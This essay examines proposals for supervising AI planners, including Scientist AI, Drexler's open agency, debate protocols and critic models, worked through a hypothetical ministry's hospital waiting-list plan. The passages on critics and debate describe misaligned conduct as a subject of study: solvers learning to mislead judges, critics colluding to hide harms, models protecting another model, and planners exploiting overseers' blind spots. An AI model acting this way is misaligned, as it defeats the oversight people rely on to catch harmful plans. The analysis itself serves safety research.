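Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper also offers a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions. It groups possible predictors by how well they score in training. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most:

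*C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training could make them 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on the same kind of weighting as the earlier dispute about plans drawn at random. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards the effects of the predictor's answers. Both expectations rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and a predictor could still acquire a hidden aim by accident. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the system that prepares the training data must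 do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

Even if the assumptions hold, the proof would not protect the ministry from a single bad forecast about a plan. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, says the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Missing the harm in a file-closing step could be an honest mistake. The proof addresses hidden goals, so it is most useful against traps.

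Traps could still come from whatever writes the drafts. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that supplies creative ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. If the generator had its own goals and could predict the estimator's mistakes, it could exploit those mistakes as it would an official's. Bengio and colleagues therefore required in 2025 that the checking AI be at least as capable as the one it checks.

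Some critics think the proposal distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems, and expect its protections to fail against superhuman AI. Bengio has become more ambitious and, according to Wiblin's interview with him, now believes that developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would meet the demand for AI that acts, but give up much of the restriction on action that made the original design attractive.

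Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks suggest he saw some value in part of this approach. He thought an AI that did science only with observations it had not influenced would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He objected that such an AI could not do anything drastic enough to save the world. The ministry's problem is much smaller, so good forecasts could help it even if he was right.

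### Very short plans

In the same debate, Ngo suggested training the planner with a strong penalty on detail, so that it would write only the broad outline of a plan. He hoped this would reduce the manipulation in its plans.

Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part. He also answered the same idea with his one-line program for saving the world, arguing that the danger of a plan depends on how hard it was to find, however short it is. Ngo replied that he did not yet have a particular plan in mind and was trying to clarify the general question.

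Yudkowsky's reply is about how capable the planner must be, but Ngo's restriction limits how much of that capability reaches the reader. Choosing one of 1,000 headlines conveys only about 10 bits, which leaves little room for a booby trap. Suppose the ministry's planner works through millions of simulated timetables and returns the sentence "Book scans before the first appointment, not after it". However hard this advice was to find, officials can understand it and try it in one hospital.

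If the planner returned only a one-sentence plan, officials would have to work out the details themselves, so any omissions in those details would be the kind people already make. Given the plan "Tidy the waiting lists", officials would have to decide what happens to patients who don't reply, and they might still close those patients' files. Some harmful plans also fit into one sentence, such as "Give one national body control of every hospital's budget".

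A short plan doesn't help when the difficulty is in the details, as with Yudkowsky's microscopic machines. Limiting the plan's length also doesn't limit the search for it. To find the sentence about scans, the planner might need detailed predictions of how patients and staff behave, and it could break into hospital records to get them. Once the planner had those predictions, somebody in the ministry could remove the length limit and ask for the full plan.

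## Using separate systems to propose, criticise and carry out plans

Counterfactual oracles, MONA and the Scientist AI are attempts to make one system safe enough to consult. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can instead use different AI systems to propose, criticise and carry out plans, and choose among the plans themselves. This is probably the strongest case for search-and-select, because it allows for extremely capable planners that nobody fully trusts.

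### Drexler's division of labour

Drexler developed the idea in a later series of essays. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides the work into four jobs. AI models compete to write proposals and critiques. People choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small tasks, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, another essay in the series, compares this arrangement to how human organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no single person understood the whole project.

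Drexler thinks that using separate systems to propose, criticise and carry out plans makes strong planning usable, because no system controls the whole path from an idea to its result. A proposer could steer the outcome only if its plan got past rival proposers, critics, the people choosing between plans, and the agents carrying it out. He also expects less pressure to gather resources, because a system that has to finish a fixed job within a budget does better by using less and has no use for resources once the job is done.

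Drexler applied this to cancer research. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that cancer research is many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. Different systems could do them, supervised by reviewers, regulators and doctors. Nobody would need to ask one machine for the most effective plan out of all possible plans, as the researcher in Wentworth's example does.

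Limiting each task does not limit the combined effect of all the tasks, though, just as a quantilizer's limit on each plan does not limit the combined effect of a series of plans. If 100 agents each transferred one hospital's budget to the national body, they could all stay within their limits while together moving 100 budgets. One commenter on *the open agency model*, Drexler's name for this arrangement, similarly compared it to harmful corporations made up of good people. Drexler would answer that people monitor the plan and can change it, but someone would then have to check the combined effect of the tasks.

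Soares had a more basic objection. He expected that dividing the work would either leave the separate systems too weak to matter or make one of them so capable that its developers would face the whole alignment problem again. Drexler writes that systems can divide the labour without being less competent, and that very capable models could fill every role. His case therefore depends on whether the other systems and the people can catch what a powerful proposer gets wrong.

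### Advice that does not aim to persuade

Drexler would also have proposers score plans as if people had already agreed to follow them, which removes the reward for persuasion. An adviser that cares about results would otherwise rank a piece of advice by:

chance that people follow it × result if they follow it

Suppose one plan would cut the average wait by eight weeks, and officials have a 50% chance of approving it. Another would cut it by six weeks, but its description plays down the costs, so it has a 90% chance of approval. The adviser multiplies the weeks saved by the chance of approval, which gives 4 for the first plan and 5.4 for the second, so it recommends the misleading one. Drexler's rule counts only the weeks each plan would save if carried out, so it favours the first.

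He would also have advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences may not fit into a single score. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the final choice themselves.

Drexler concedes two limits. Companies that compete for customers may still prefer systems whose advice is appealing. Removing the incentive to persuade also does not stop a plan from meeting its objective in a harmful way. Whether a plan does so depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed, so the critics are very important.

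### Checking one flaw instead of a whole plan

Suppose the ministry gives its 80-page plan for cleaning up the waiting list to a critic, a separate AI system whose task is to find ways the plan could harm patients. The critic reports that step nineteen could make the 20 longest-waiting patients lose their places.

The critic's objection lets officials read step nineteen, find the 20 patients on the list and telephone them, instead of searching all 80 pages for possible harm. The same check will show if the critic is wrong, so officials do not have to trust it. But if the critic reports no problems, they have nothing specific to check, and the report is reassuring only if the critic is both competent and honest.

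In the earlier calculation, officials approved 18 harmful plans and 10 harmless ones. If a critic points out the harm in 12 of the 18, and officials confirm it each time, six harmful plans and 10 harmless ones remain. The chance that an approved plan is harmful falls from 64% to 38%. False alarms about the 10 harmless plans waste some time, but the ministry doesn't lose any good plans if officials check the alarms properly.

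People may carry out a check incorrectly. For example, an official who looks at the waiting list after the files have closed will find no long waits on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates the chance of such a mistake from the chance that the check itself passes a false claim.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps when the judge is a weaker AI. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with one in which the judge saw only the solver's defence of its own answer.

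The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference in the other two. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and adding rebuttals made no measurable difference.

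Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judges checked much less once they had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the ministry could easily test both conditions by giving its critic and its officials some old plans whose results are known, and watching whether the officials look anything up.

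### Debate as a way to narrow a disagreement

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which is right, and the winner earns a reward. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack.

They also proved, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, that a judge who can make only quick checks can get correct answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

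The judge can manage this because the debaters narrow the dispute. If an argument has 1,024 steps, the critic can point to the half that contains the mistake, then to half of that, and so on. After 10 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some code, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. They end up disagreeing about whether the company's live system uses the version of a software library described in the documentation. A person can check which version it uses without understanding the rest of the code.

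Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for either the true or the false statement and answered questions.

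| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and is a poor basis for approving a hospital plan. The weighted vote did better, which is a reason to have several officials judge separately. Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the answer. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority who were right abandoned their answers more often than judges who were wrong adopted the correct one. In diverse groups, the opposite happened.

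When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The ministry should therefore be cautious about replacing its officials with an AI judge.

### Training with a critic present

The experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on a judge's approval can teach it to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other it also saw a critique, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver did not. A single model learned to be both solver and critic.

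Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which was more useful than the higher peak because developers who have no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when to stop training.

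Debate also let the critic mislead the judge in a new way. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this can keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Mathematics answers are much easier to mark than plans, so the result does not show how well a critic would protect someone judging hospital policy.

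### When nobody can find the flaw

Narrowing a dispute works only if the critic can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an argument in which that is practically impossible. A debater claims that a huge number is prime, meaning that no smaller number above 1 divides it. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. A quick test shows both the debater and the critic that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But finding a false claim would require factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly, so the critic loses despite being right.

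A hospital plan could have a similar flaw. Suppose the plan would remove 500 more patients from waiting lists than the hospitals can treat, and the planner divides the patients into 1,000 groups and claims that each group is fine. The totals show that some patients will be removed without treatment, but the critic may be unable to say which ones.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' "prover-estimator" debate, one system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, without having to find any flaw in the argument. The prover then chooses a claim for further debate and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gets a higher reward if the estimator was badly wrong in that direction.

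Suppose one of 10 claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing even though it has hidden its mistake well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, stability requires that:

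chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means the argument's conclusion can still hold despite some mistakes. Suppose evening scans shortened waits in 8 of 12 trials. At least two of those eight results would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each result has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing.

The claim that none of a plan's 80 steps harms anybody is much less stable, because one harmful step makes it false. Here ρ is 80, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to an 80% doubt about the plan. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when they are true. It therefore seems better suited to checking that evening scans work than to checking that a long plan has no side effects.

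The guarantee is also only theoretical so far. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an earlier version of the main theorem. The estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round. In the paper's formula for this work, going from five to ten claims multiplies one factor by about 33,000.

A pure search could produce an argument like this by accident, but would not favour it unless its score rewarded winning debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so a system rewarded for winning may find them without anyone intending it.

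### Critics with the same blind spots

The critic may also miss whatever the proposer missed. This problem applies fully to pure search, because two systems can share a blind spot without either having goals.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how much language models' mistakes overlap. They built on an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

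(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy instead agree on 94%, the measure is 0.67 and they are both wrong on 7%. The second model then shares seven of the first model's 10 mistakes per 100 questions, instead of one. Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

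"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

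*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or share a developer or underlying design. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Shared blind spots can remove most of the benefit of adding critics. In the example above, one critic approved 16 plans, six of them harmful. A second critic of the same quality with independent blind spots would catch four of those six, lowering the chance that an approved plan is harmful from 38% to 17%. If it had the same blind spots as the first, the chance would stay at 38%.

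A person may be a better second critic than another AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the predictions of three equally good forecasters leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance (the spread of their errors), where *r* is the correlation. That is about 85% for the three models and 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

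However, a critic can be useful even if it is a copy of the proposer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the same model played both roles, and its critiques still helped three of the five judges. Such a critic could catch omissions like the one in the list-cleaning plan. The proposer ranks plans only by the average wait, but a copy that has to look for harm to patients can use the information both have about missed text messages. It will miss only the harms that the model cannot recognise or does not check for.

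Officials could therefore choose critics from different developers, give one the patient records and another the budgets, and ask a few doctors to look for problems independently. Goel and colleagues' results come mainly from multiple-choice questions, so the ministry would still need to measure how often its own critics make the same mistakes when reviewing plans.

### Critics that stay silent on purpose

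Critics could also notice a harm and agree to hide it. This objection applies only to systems with their own goals, since a pure search gains nothing from protecting another system's plan.

Drexler thinks that developers can easily prevent such collusion. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving them opposing tasks and few ways to communicate, and letting any one of them expose the rest. Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to use varied systems anyway, because varied proposers and critics give better answers.

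If 10 critics notice a trap and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, there is about a 3% chance that all of them stay silent. If they are copies of one model that all behave the same way, that chance is 70%. Drexler's argument is therefore weaker the more alike the critics are, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that capable models are becoming more alike in their mistakes. Similar mistakes do not imply shared goals, but similar training might produce both.

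Drexler bases his view on reasoning about incentives, not experiments. Anthropic's 2026 case studies, which include models protecting another model, are a reason to test that view. The ministry could plant a harmful step in some plans and see how often each critic reports it, although a capable critic might recognise the test.

### Searching for plans that critics miss

Even honest critics miss some flaws, and a strong search can find plans whose flaws they miss, just as it can find plans that exploit a grader's errors. This can happen in a pure search as soon as the critics' verdicts become part of its score, for example if the generator writes thousands of drafts and submits the one that draws the fewest objections.

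If officials instead discard each plan with a confirmed flaw, and the generator learns nothing from the rejections, the first plan to pass still has a 38% chance of being harmful, however many plans were rejected before it.

A planner with its own goals can exploit the critics' predictable mistakes even if their verdicts don't affect its score, just as it would exploit the officials' mistakes.

One reply is that the critics can improve too. Kenton and colleagues trained the solver and the critic together, so the solver could not just learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. But the judge stayed fixed, and the critic's wins with long-winded arguments show that both systems could still exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the ministry, the judges are the officials, who do not gain reading time or attention as the AI systems improve.

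The ministry can also keep one critic in reserve. Officials would use the others while they revise the plan, and run the reserved critic only on the version they intend to approve. If it finds a serious flaw, they should drop the plan instead of editing it until the objection disappears.
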